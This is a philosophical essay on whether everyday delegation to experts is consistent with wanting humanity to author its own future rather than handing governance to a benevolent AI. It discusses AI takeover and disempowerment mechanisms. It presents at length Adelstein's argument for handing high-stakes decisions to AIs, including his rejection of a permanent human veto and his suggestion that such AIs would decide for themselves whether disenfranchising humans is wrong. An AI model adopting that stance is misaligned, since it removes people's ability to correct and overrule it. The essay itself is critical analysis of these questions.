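# Everyday delegation to experts and institutions, and the wish for humanity to author its own future

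## What it means to want humanity to author its own future

A patient who agrees to have a gallbladder removed normally lets the surgeon decide where to cut, which instruments to use and what to do if an artery is not where the scan showed it. The patient is unconscious and decides none of this, yet hardly anyone would call it a loss of control over one's life. Now suppose humanity lets an artificial intelligence (AI) choose humanity's form of government, including which offices exist, who fills them, which laws hold and for what purpose. Suppose too that the AI does this better than people would have. Many people would still object, including some who could not name a law they would change.

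People who object to the AI government would miss collective self-authorship, in which humanity decides the main course of its own future. They value this for its own sake and not only for its results. Yet they constantly delegate, letting another person, body or system do or decide something they could have done or decided themselves. A patient could read up on surgical techniques and insist on one of them, but most patients would rather not. People also leave contracts to lawyers, bridges to engineers and prices to markets. Accepting all this while objecting to the AI government may be inconsistent. Philosophers handle questions of consistency by adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit (reflective equilibrium). The answer here depends a good deal on what the objectors want.

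Collective self-authorship differs from individual autonomy, which is a person's control over her own life. A society could let every adult choose a job, a partner and a religion while a machine set its laws and long-term plans. Its members would have individual autonomy but very little collective say over the society's future. The opposite case is more familiar, in which a people with full authority over its own future votes to forbid some way of life. The nearest political idea is the self-determination of peoples, but that concerns one people among others rather than the whole species.

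Wanting humanity to author its own future is also different from wanting good outcomes. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild form in which people stay rich while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The paper argues that this would be an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it had chosen. The scenario has critics, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), but the judgement that it would be a loss does not depend on how likely it is.

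Survival is not enough either. In the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, robots protect human life and prevent pain but disregard liberty. Although everyone lives, Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), still counts the future of humankind as lost. He wants to avoid handing humanity's destiny to an external god, even a kindly one, but adds that such a god would be better than being dead. For him, at least, humanity authoring its own future is valuable, but other things can outweigh it.

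In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what human disempowerment means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three mechanisms from his work. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. Incapacitation undermines people's power to acquire desirable things. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to the loss of collective self-authorship, and it could in principle happen to people who are not bullied and have all they need.

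### Statements of the wish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, stated the wish most directly in two essays published by January 2009. *Amputation of Destiny* considers the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's novels. Its people are healthy, live for about four hundred years and lack for nothing, and superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky objects to the Minds' presence, not just to how much they meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are meant to be the heroes contribute little. He then asks whether readers would not prefer a world with the same technology, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity, but without Minds "to usurp the role of main character".

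Holding everything else equal separates this wish from a wish for comfort or safety. Yudkowsky also denies that he wants to ban minds greater than ours. People might grow into such minds over time, and might later create others that are powerful from the start. He wants the people who already exist to grow first and then decide what sort of galaxy to create, instead of having a superintelligence decide for them. He has little more to offer a reader who answers his question the other way, and he doesn't claim to, since he holds that we have only our own preferences to build the future from.

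One commenter on the essay objected that human societies need something like the Minds to protect them from people who seek glory by force. This objection concerns outcomes, which Yudkowsky had stipulated away, though it does cast doubt on whether the world he stipulates could exist. Another comment is harder to dismiss. If people can grow into Minds, somebody will do it at once and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. The main character would be human, but nearly all of humanity would be as overshadowed as before. Because the wish is for collective self-authorship, rule by a single enhanced human would not fulfil it.

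In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky draws a contrast close to the one between the surgeon and the AI government. If he were trying to cure cancer, he writes, he would not care whether he or an AI cured it, so long as somebody did. But he does care about actually making his own way in life, not merely believing that he does. An example about money shows what this requires. An AI predicts that a man, left alone, will earn $999,750. Its goal is for him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250. On one view, he has made 99.975 per cent of the money himself. On another, he had no influence on the total, because the AI would have made up any shortfall, even the whole million if he had earned nothing. A different AI has a general policy of giving him $1,000,000 and letting him earn what he can on top, for a total of $1,999,750. Defenders of the second view accept that this AI helps more and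 constrains less, since each dollar he earns is one he would otherwise have lacked. How much of a life remains one's own therefore depends on whether acting differently would have changed the result, and the amount of help is a poor guide to that.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches a related position without considering superintelligence. He argues against theories that define well-being as an end state, such as pleasure or satisfied preferences. A government could bring about such a state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, without its citizens doing anything. He thinks the core of well-being is successful engagement with valuable pursuits. Similarly, he argues that people value taking part in self-government partly because it leads to better decisions and partly because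 it affirms their standing as free and equal members of the community.

Tasioulas contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. In diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, so it makes little difference whether a doctor or a machine provides it. In sentencing, a robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but we would still lose the reciprocity among fellow citizens that he regards as central to the rule of law. He is writing mostly about AI systems with narrow tasks and about citizens within a state, so applying his argument to humanity as a whole takes a further step. Not everyone shares his attachment to human self-government, either. He mentions a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI.

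### Three versions

Humanity is hard to describe as the author of anything because, as Chin and colleagues observe, it has no defined center of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. At this scale, they understand control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. They also report a more radical view, that humans never had control and so cannot lose it. How serious a problem this is depends on what authorship requires, and there are at least three accounts of that.

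The direct version of the wish is that humans should make the important decisions themselves. An elected convention that debates and votes on each article of a new constitution satisfies this version, even if its members use AI systems to forecast the effects of their drafts. Letting an AI choose the constitution violates it, even if voters can repeal the document a year later. The weak point of the direct version is the word "important". A surgeon's decisions can determine whether a patient lives, so a defender has to explain why people may delegate those decisions but not the choice of a constitution.

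The more permissive final-say version lets humans delegate decisions as long as they keep a working power to set the aims and take the decisions back. The repealable constitution now passes if voters set its aims, can find out how it is working, and could govern without the AI if they had to. It fails if voters keep the legal right of repeal but nobody remembers how to run the courts or the power grid without the AI.

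Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal shows how hard it can be to tell whether an arrangement leaves humanity in charge of its future. The AI he describes would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny, and he thought the system would replace itself or shut down if these extrapolated wishes turned out to be against the arrangement. But the AI would be acting on its own prediction of those wishes, which can override what people want today if it foresees that they will later recoil from it. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for it. Until then, decisions would ultimately rest on the AI's forecast, and it is at best doubtful that this would give humanity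 the final say. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and return a single yes or no. This would be a real human veto, but only one person would hold it and it would end once the system was running, so it falls well short of a continuing power to take decisions back.

On the participation version, the future should result from what humans do, whether or not anyone planned it. A living language satisfies this, since its speakers make it over centuries, though hardly any of them mean to. An AI would violate it by fixing in advance the constitution people will have in two hundred years, and quietly compensating for any election, strike or movement that would lead elsewhere. This would be the $250 gift on the scale of a civilisation. People would campaign, vote and draft, and might do nearly all of the visible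 work, but they would have ended up with the same constitution even if they had campaigned for a different one.

A world can satisfy one version and fail another. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that the least harmful help from a superintelligence might be a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand them and shape their futures together. Such a world does well on participation, but it fails the direct version if the AI picked the rules, and also the final-say version if people cannot change them. A population that revised its AI's aims every ten years and otherwise did nothing would have the final say but little participation. Yudkowsky drew on all three ideas within five years, apparently without needing to separate them. The later sections test each version against everyday delegation, because a practice that damages one may be harmless to another.

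### Why the question is about value

A handoff is the transfer of society's most important decisions to AI systems. If the AI would decide badly, people have an obvious reason to resist a handoff, just as they have an obvious reason to refuse a bad surgeon, and comparing the two cases would teach us nothing about self-authorship. It is harder to explain why people should resist when the AI would decide well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that an aligned AI (one that reliably serves human interests) could be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. Handing over control might even increase people's effective control of their situation.

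That last claim is partly right. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A capable, well-meaning AI would clearly help humanity achieve its goals, but the wish for self-authorship is mostly about setting them. A handoff could give humanity more of what it wants but a smaller part in working out what to want. Whether that is a good exchange is a question about value, which forecasts of the AI's competence can't settle.

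For this reason, the argument assumes from here on that the AI would decide well. Jakub Growiec does something similar in *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), where he asks what a good future could look like in a world that a superintelligence controls. If deciding well includes giving proper weight to people's wish to decide for themselves, a sufficiently good AI might hand the decision back, and the assumption would then settle the question in advance. So "well" has to mean well in every respect other than authorship, such as health, wealth, peace, fairness and personal freedom.

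There may also be no single best answer for the AI to find. Tasioulas points out that values such as justice and mercy often cannot be ranked on one scale, which leaves several defensible choices and no best one. He sees this as a reason to leave such choices to humans, who form their tastes and characters by making them. This argument is strong for large political questions, where the options differ in kind, but weaker for the surgeon, who usually has one aim and a good idea of which method serves it. Even in politics, a defender of self-authorship cannot rely on it alone, since some questions presumably do have better and worse answers.

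The assumption that the AI decides well stays in place until the section on whether a delegation can be taken back, because one of the main reasons for wanting to be able to take one back is that the delegate may turn out to be wrong.

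## The argument from everyday delegation

Consider someone who wants humanity to author its own future but leaves her gallbladder to a surgeon and her savings to a pension fund. A critic could put this argument to her:

1. People delegate widely, to doctors, lawyers, engineers, governments and markets.
2. On reflection they endorse this, and they do not count it as lost authorship.
3. Delegating humanity's main decisions to an AI that decides better differs from everyday delegation in no respect that matters.
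4. We should judge like cases alike.
5. So delegating humanity's main decisions to such an AI is no loss of authorship either.

People who accept everyday delegation have no good reason to reject similar delegation to AI as a loss of authorship. This argument from consistency doesn't apply to people who reject everyday delegation, such as someone who treats his own injuries and distrusts all governments. And if people are wrong to think that everyday delegation involves no loss of authorship, then consistency implies that similar delegation to AI involves a loss too.

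The argument also moves from individual lives to humanity's future. A patient is at most the author of her own life, whereas the conclusion is about the future of humanity as a whole. Governments and markets are closer to the AI case than surgeons are, because they settle things for whole populations. Premise 3 has to bridge whatever gap remains, and each version of the wish suggests a reason to reject the premise. It may matter that everyday delegates are human (on the direct version), that people can dismiss them (on the final-say version), or that prices result from what people themselves do (on the participation version).

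### Adelstein's case for a handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that in the best future humans would not make most high-stakes decisions. His main reason is that AIs could make better ones, since he thinks they could surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. He wants these AIs to be "reflective", meaning that they revise their values in response to moral argument. He says that nearly every past society committed grave moral errors, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first not to.

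He uses everyday delegation as an analogy for handing power to AIs. He calls representative democracy a form of handoff, since citizens give power to the people they elect, and suggests that giving it to wise AIs could be even better. He adds that people leave the future to later generations whose values they will not fully share, and that a chief executive might hand over to a more competent successor.

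He would not hand off decisions to today's AIs, and sets six conditions for doing so. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming (secretly pursuing other aims). They must be good at philosophy and care about finding moral truths, which could be checked with benchmarks or surveys of professional philosophers. They must not lock in their present values, but their preferences must change only for good reasons. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given. Finally, they need a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which humans make the high-stakes decisions in consultation with them. A follow-up by Bentham's Bulldog, *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AIs will be good enough at philosophy.

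Most of these conditions serve to establish that the AI would decide better, which the consistency argument assumes. So he may still see the two handoffs as alike, even though voters demand nothing like this of a parliamentary candidate. He also wants an early handoff to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention, again because of the risk of error. He does not favour a permanent human veto, because giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would not improve Carlsen's play. In a podcast for Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, he discussed whether humans should be able to take control back at all or should "tie ourselves to the mast".

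Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humans. One is that AIs with better moral judgement than ours would know if disenfranchisement were a serious wrong and would act accordingly. That may be so, but it leaves the AIs to decide whether humanity should author its own future.

Another answer concerns digital minds, sentient beings that run on computers, which he expects to make up nearly all future sentient beings. He argues that if humans keep all the power, they will exclude far more beings than a handoff would, so he proposes giving digital minds political rights, after which their numbers would shift power to them. This is a serious point about justice, but it isn't delegation. A country that extends the vote to a large excluded group has not asked the group to decide on its behalf, and the old electorate loses influence even if the reform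 is just. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large slice of resources while AIs direct the rest of the cosmos. This concedes a great deal to people who care about humanity's own future and have no particular plans for distant galaxies.

The answer closest to the consistency argument is that, on several plausible views, the quality of society's decisions matters and not who makes them. We elect representatives instead of voting on everything, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. The example of children is the weakest, because adults decide for children on the understanding that they will grow up and take over. Few people would want to remain children forever, even with kind parents. In the cancer example, everyone agrees on the aim, which is often untrue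 in politics. He concludes only that he finds it plausible that democratic participation has instrumental value, meaning that its value lies in its results.

One reader who replied to the essay in Forethought's newsletter pointed out that the vast majority of people already lack political power and might have more agency in their own lives under a benevolent AI ruler. This is a good point about individual autonomy, but it is less relevant to collective self-authorship, since an electorate can change a country's direction even when each voter's influence is close to zero.

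His last answer is that the stakes are too high for disenfranchisement to decide the matter. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the number literally. He reasons that if AIs are more likely than humans to consider these minds' interests, a handoff would in expectation benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say. Someone could agree that this benefit would outweigh any loss to humans and still hold that they would lose something of value, whereas the consistency argument is supposed to show that they would not.

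### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers would normally use John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to decide whether someone can accept everyday delegation and still object to the AI government. In 1951 Rawls, an American political philosopher, proposed starting from considered judgements, and in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described how to bring judgements and principles into equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

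The first step is to keep only considered judgements. These are judgements a person makes confidently when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Suppose two judgements remain: that the surgeon takes away none of the patient's authorship, and that the AI government would take away much of humanity's.

Next she looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend to new cases. She might try "whoever makes a decision is its author". That explains her judgement about the AI government, but it implies that the surgeon takes away authorship too. She might instead try "delegating to someone who decides better never takes away authorship", which fits her judgement about the surgeon but implies that the AI government doesn't take away authorship either. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either one, and she goes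 back and forth until they agree.

If she allows only minor changes to her initial judgements, she reaches a narrow equilibrium, which can be too easy. For example, the principle "delegation costs authorship only when the delegate is an AI" fits both of her judgements without explaining them. Rawls favoured a wide equilibrium, which requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences as well. He doubted that anyone could consider all of them. Her firmest convictions remain what he called "provisional fixed points", which she may still give up.

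In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels described wide equilibrium as having three parts, which are considered judgements, principles and background theories. He required the background theories to support the principles on partly independent grounds. Suppose our defender of self-authorship backs her principle against AI rule with a theory of what authorship is. If her only evidence for the theory is that AI rule seems wrong to her, the theory adds nothing to the judgement she started with. She needs a theory she would have reason to accept even if nobody had ever thought of AI.

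### Three ways out

The defender has three ways to reconcile her views in response to the consistency argument. She can care less about humanity deciding its own future, or stop caring about it altogether. She can stop endorsing everyday delegation. Or she can deny premise 3 by finding a relevant difference between everyday delegation and delegation to AI.

Withdrawing the endorsement is more attractive for some practices than for others. A citizen might conclude that courts and central banks settle too much, and call for more referendums, but hardly anyone will conclude that patients should direct their own operations. A milder form of withdrawal changes no practice. Premise 2 combines two claims, that people endorse everyday delegation and that they see no loss of authorship in it. The defender can keep the first claim and drop the second. She would still choose the surgeon, but admits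 that she loses something of value in exchange for a better operation.

The defender might also reject premise 4 by treating the wish for self-authorship as a taste. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people don't much mind whether their culinary tastes are coherent. On this view, wanting human-made constitutions and surgeon-made incisions is no more inconsistent than wanting home cooking on Sundays and takeaways on Tuesdays. Yudkowsky, who thinks we have only our own preferences to build the future from, might be content with this. But the defender could then no longer give people who lack the taste any reason to share it. If an AI would govern much better than humans do, she would be asking those people to accept worse government for the sake of a preference they don't have.

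### Habit and considered judgement

People's behaviour supports premise 1 well enough. Premise 2 is about what they think on reflection, and behaviour is poor evidence of that when they have no practical alternative. A villager who uses the only clinic within a day's travel may endorse the arrangement or merely put up with it. Someone who could not live without a service also has a motive to think depending on it doesn't harm her, which is the kind of personal stake Rawls wanted to exclude.

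Better evidence comes from people who could have done the job themselves. A lawyer who hires another lawyer for her divorce knows what she is handing over and could have kept it. An engineer who pays a builder to extend his house is in much the same position. If they see no loss of authorship in this, their judgement seems considered. No one is in a comparable position with government or the price system. People can emigrate, but only to another state, and no individual can opt out of market prices. So premise 2 is best supported when a person delegates her own task and least supported when institutions settle things for everyone. A handoff to AI would be much more like the second case, which weakens the consistency argument.

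Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would not exclude doubtful judgements at the start. They think the method is stronger if it assesses them along with everything else. On their approach, the defender may include habitual acceptance of government, but she should ask whether she still accepts it after considering how she came to do so. This seems the better policy here, since a strict filter might leave very few judgements on either side. Nobody has lived under a benevolent AI government, so judgements about one come largely from imagination and fiction, and many people make them while frightened of AI. These judgements therefore don't clearly meet Rawls's conditions either.

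### Differences and rationalisations

When the defender proposes a difference between everyday delegation and the AI case, a critic may suspect that she invented it to protect a verdict she had already reached. The defender can check this by applying the difference to cases that don't involve AI. Suppose she says that handing decisions to an AI takes away authorship because nobody can follow its reasoning. Few patients can follow their surgeon's reasoning, and an experienced surgeon may be unable to explain why one spot looked safer than another. If this doesn't trouble her, opacity is probably not her reason. She can also imagine an AI that explains every decision in plain language. If she would object to it just as much, she should look for another reason. Failing these checks is evidence about her motives, though, and a difference she found while looking for an excuse could still matter.

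Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a more general way to expose status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they report, one group of Californian electricity customers had very reliable service and a second group had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their combination of reliability and price, and 5.7 per cent chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one. It is hard to believe that both groups just happened to have the service that suited them.

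The test applies to any quantity that could be higher or lower. We ask someone who thinks raising it would have bad overall consequences whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they must explain why the present level can't be improved on, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Very few of the possible levels are local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the actual level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord had human intelligence in mind. Many people who think it would be bad to raise it also think it would be bad to lower it.

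The defender doesn't want people to delegate more of society's important decisions by handing them to AI, but she probably doesn't want them to delegate fewer either, with laypeople setting interest rates and approving medicines. She therefore needs to explain why the share they delegate now is about right. Bostrom and Ord consider the argument that an evolved trait is probably near its best level because natural selection would otherwise have changed it. They reply that circumstances change. The human sweet tooth, for example, helped when calories were scarce but now causes obesity. A defender could likewise argue that our institutions have adapted over centuries, but they did so when all the available delegates were human.

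The defender has a better explanation, which is that authorship is one value among several and the present level of delegation balances it against results. Let *d* be the share of important decisions that people delegate, *R*(*d*) the value of the results, *A*(*d*) the authorship that remains and *w* the weight of authorship. The total value is then *R*(*d*) + *wA*(*d*). As *d* rises, results improve, because specialists decide better, but authorship falls. If each further step improves results by less than the last and reduces authorship by at least as much, there can be a best level somewhere in the middle, where the gain in results from delegating slightly more equals *w* times the loss of authorship. Such a balance is reasonable, but an AI that decides better than human specialists would improve results more at each step, so the best level of *d* would rise. The defender then has to accept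 more delegation than we have now, unless handing decisions to an AI reduces authorship in a way that handing them to a surgeon does not. She therefore still has to find a relevant difference between the two.

The reversal test has limits here. Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the possibility that the value of a state of affairs depends on how people brought it about, which is exactly what matters to many who want humanity to author its own future. They also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and a handoff would be one of the largest. The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that there is another way to meet the burden of proof. The bias can also favour delegation, since people who prefer whatever electricity service they have may also endorse whatever delegations they grew up with, and that would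 weaken premise 2.

### A lower weight

Suppose the defender does all this and reaches a wide equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that this would not be enough to justify her view. Someone could be confident, under all of Rawls's conditions, that morality requires killing people at random, and could then find principles to match. His beliefs would be consistent with one another but still unreasonable. Defenders of the method reply that examining rival theories and arguments makes a view more credible than it would otherwise be. They add that a person who starts from a wild commitment may reach bad conclusions, much as a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism would.

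Even with that reply, the consistency argument shows only that the defender's attitudes conflict unless everyday delegation and the AI government differ in a relevant way. She could consistently give up the wish, or she could conclude that specialists and officials already decide far too much. To show that she should give up the wish, a critic would need a further reason to trust people's acceptance of everyday delegation more than their objection to the AI government.

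Everyday delegation can more easily show that authorship does not outweigh everything else. A person who values privacy but lives in a crowded city shows only that she will give up some privacy for other things, not that privacy is worthless to her. In the same way, someone who admits that delegation slightly reduces her authorship, and delegates anyway, treats authorship as a value that good results can outweigh. If she had thought of the wish for authorship as absolute, she must now give it less weight, but if she already thought other things could outweigh it, as Yudkowsky did when he preferred a kindly god to extinction, she may have little to revise.

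It is much harder to say how low the weight on authorship should be. Everyday delegations are mostly small, and what people accept in exchange for giving up a little of something may be a bad guide to what they would accept for nearly all of it. An employee who sells forty hours of her week at a given wage would not sell every waking hour at the same rate, since the last few free hours are worth far more to her than the first few she gave up. If authorship is like that, people could delegate as freely as they do now and still have strong reason to refuse a handoff. But that reason would depend on how much authorship the handoff took away, and a proposal like Adelstein's, which leaves humans the solar system, might take away less than they fear.

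## What we hand over to an expert

A patient can let a surgeon do four different things: tell her what an operation would probably achieve, carry out a decision she has made, make the decision for her, or have authority over her, so that she has to follow his instructions whether or not she agrees. She can allow some of these without allowing the others. A critic who asserts premise 3 treats delegation as a single thing that varies only in amount. Because the four can be separated, the critic has to say which of them everyday delegation and an AI government have in common.

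### Information, execution, decision and authority

Most professionals do more than one of these things.

| | Informs | Carries out | Decides | Has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Estimates the risks of an operation | Operates | How to stop unexpected bleeding | No, except in compulsory treatment |
| Lawyer | Estimates the chance of winning | Drafts and files the papers | Which arguments to lead with | No |
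| Bridge engineer | Says what load a design can bear | Designs the bridge the council wants | Which girders to use | No |
| Court-appointed guardian | Explains the state of the ward's finances | Pays the ward's bills | Where the ward lives | Yes, within the court's order |

Doctors, lawyers and engineers all make decisions, but they make them to achieve aims that somebody else has set. If a council orders a road bridge and then decides it wants a footbridge, the engineer can advise against the change but can't overrule the council.

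Courts sometimes have to decide where a professional's authority ends. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), Robert McCoy faced the death penalty for three murders and insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to save his life. The US Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that a lawyer may choose the arguments but the defendant chooses the objective of his defence. The lawyer may well have had the better plan for avoiding execution, but a defendant might care more about not admitting that he killed members of his family.

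The guardian's position is different because the person she decides for hasn't delegated anything to her, unless he chose her years earlier by signing a power of attorney in case he developed dementia. A court appoints her only when it finds that he can no longer make decisions about his own affairs, and her choice of nursing home then stands even if he objects. Courts don't appoint guardians for competent adults just because somebody else would decide better, and few adults would want them to. This is awkward for the critic, because here everyday practice doesn't treat superior competence as a justification for authority.

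Even very good advice gives an expert no authority over the person advised. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's case of a financial expert who tells someone how best to save for retirement. He would do best to follow all her instructions, but she has no standing to demand that he does. To think otherwise would be what David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. The saver also remains responsible for his choice if he follows the advice, whereas Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, holds that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes to the superior. Owens thinks this threatens our liberty to take responsibility for what we do.

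We mostly rely on a surgeon to provide information, carry out the operation and make some decisions about technique. An AI that chose humanity's laws and their purpose would both make the decision and hold the authority. To argue from the surgeon to the AI, the critic needs a theory of why it is also reasonable to hand over larger decisions, or authority itself.

### Believing what experts say

We can defer to experts about facts we don't understand. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that he has a particular kind of irregular heartbeat. In each case, a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, who has done the necessary research, and are not evidence for the claim itself,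 because the case that smoking causes cancer doesn't get stronger when one more person learns that researchers have made it. A chain of people trusting one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Hardwig argues that a layperson's belief based on an expert's word can be rational even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not understand it. If such belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, because each of them would have to take more on trust. Someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig therefore concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

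Hardwig admits that this reduces intellectual autonomy. A patient who doubts her cardiologist can ask other doctors about him, but then she relies on them. She can raise objections, but only the cardiologist and his colleagues can tell whether they are any good, and she may have to accept that a point is wrong even though it still seems right to her. She may reasonably refuse to defer if she suspects that he is lying, has a stake in her decision or is covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another cardiologist, who could test his arguments directly. When the best experts disagree, she has to suspend judgement or choose on a basis that Hardwig concedes is not rational. Hardwig does not think she should read up on her condition and diagnose herself.

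Experts rely on one another in much the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, who examined some two and a half million photographs to find and measure 47 events. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the group knows it although no member does. The second possibility resembles the participation version of the wish, in which humanity could author its future although no one person or body planned it.

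Hardwig restricts his argument to claims for which there can be evidence. A surgeon's estimate of the risk that an operation will kill a patient is such a claim, and the patient would be foolish to prefer her own estimate. But Hardwig's argument gives her no similar reason to let the surgeon decide how much she should mind the side effects. It also doesn't show that an AI should choose humanity's aims, even if the AI knew more than anyone else could about the consequences of each aim.

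### Letting somebody else decide

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has a theory that does cover decisions and authority. He holds that a legitimate authority serves the people under it. According to his normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act better on the reasons that already apply to him than trying to follow those reasons himself. The directive then replaces his own weighing of the reasons rather than being added to it. Peter gives the example of a flight attendant directing an evacuation. The passengers already have reason to get out quickly, and they will get out faster if they obey the attendant than if each of them picks an exit. Peter adds that the attendant has to know what he is doing. If he panicked and shouted instructions that happened to work, he would not have had legitimate authority.

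In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz also requires that authority be limited to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Without this condition, an AI that decided better than people would have a strong claim to govern them. Evacuating a plane clearly meets the condition, but choosing a husband or wife probably doesn't. Many people would turn down a matchmaker who was certain to choose better than they would.

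An AI that decides well easily meets Raz's first condition, so the dispute is mostly about the second. The defender of self-authorship can say that choosing humanity's main aims is more like choosing a spouse than planning an evacuation. That would explain why she accepts the surgeon and rejects the AI, and it passes the test for rationalisations because it doesn't depend on anything about AI. But the explanation is incomplete, because Raz's condition alone doesn't tell her which decisions it is better to make oneself. She also has to say how much worse a decision can be before it stops being better to make it oneself. Someone who would choose her own husband even if the marriage would be somewhat less happy might accept the matchmaker if her own choice would probably kill her.

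Applying the condition to a whole species raises a further difficulty. A woman who chooses her husband decides for herself, but a voter who helps to choose a constitution has one vote among millions and may have voted against the one adopted. The defender therefore has to hold that deciding together with others is a way of deciding for oneself. People who care about democracy often believe this, but the marriage example doesn't establish it.

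Peter reports that Raz conceded to Darwall that expertise alone is not enough for authority, and said that it has to combine with something else, such as a need for coordination. This explains why a flight attendant has authority and a financial adviser doesn't, since passengers get in one another's way much more than savers do. But this requirement does little to rule out an AI government, because such an AI would presumably be good at coordinating very large numbers of people.

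Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, is more permissive about delegation. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) presents Dworkin's account as two conditions, that a person identifies with her desires and values after critical reflection, and that nothing has influenced her in a way that makes this identification alien to her. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives manipulation and coercion as examples of such influences, and adds that this approach allows any values that people accept on their own. On Dworkin's account, a patient who has thought about it and wants to do whatever her doctor orders is therefore as autonomous as one who wants to examine every order. According to *Autonomy in Moral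 and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers distinguish freedom, which concerns particular acts, from autonomy, which concerns a person's overall state. This distinction helps explain how the patient can give up many choices and remain autonomous.

Dworkin's account helps the critic a good deal, because humanity might remain autonomous in his sense if it reflected carefully, without manipulation, and then endorsed a handoff. But Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. A follower who thoughtfully chose lifelong obedience to a guru might be an example. The capacity to reflect also has to last. People who could no longer seriously ask whether they wanted the AI to govern them would have lost it, however carefully their grandparents had considered the question. And humanity doesn't reflect as one person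 does. If 60 per cent of people endorsed a handoff, the other 40 per cent and everybody born later would live under an arrangement that others had endorsed.

### Aims, means and an operation

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour for democracies in which citizens choose society's aims, including the trade-offs between them, and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens would have to decide how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air, but they would not need to know how to design a pollution tax. They could stay in charge without becoming experts, provided that the experts pursued the aims they were given. This arrangement comes close to the final-say version of the wish.

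A medical example with invented numbers shows how the division works. An operation lowers a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points and raises her risk of permanent incontinence by 15. Let *D* be how bad death would be for her and *I* how bad incontinence would be. If nothing else matters and she weighs each outcome by its probability, the operation is the better choice when

0.02*D* > 0.15*I*, or *D*/*I* > 0.15/0.02 = 7.5.

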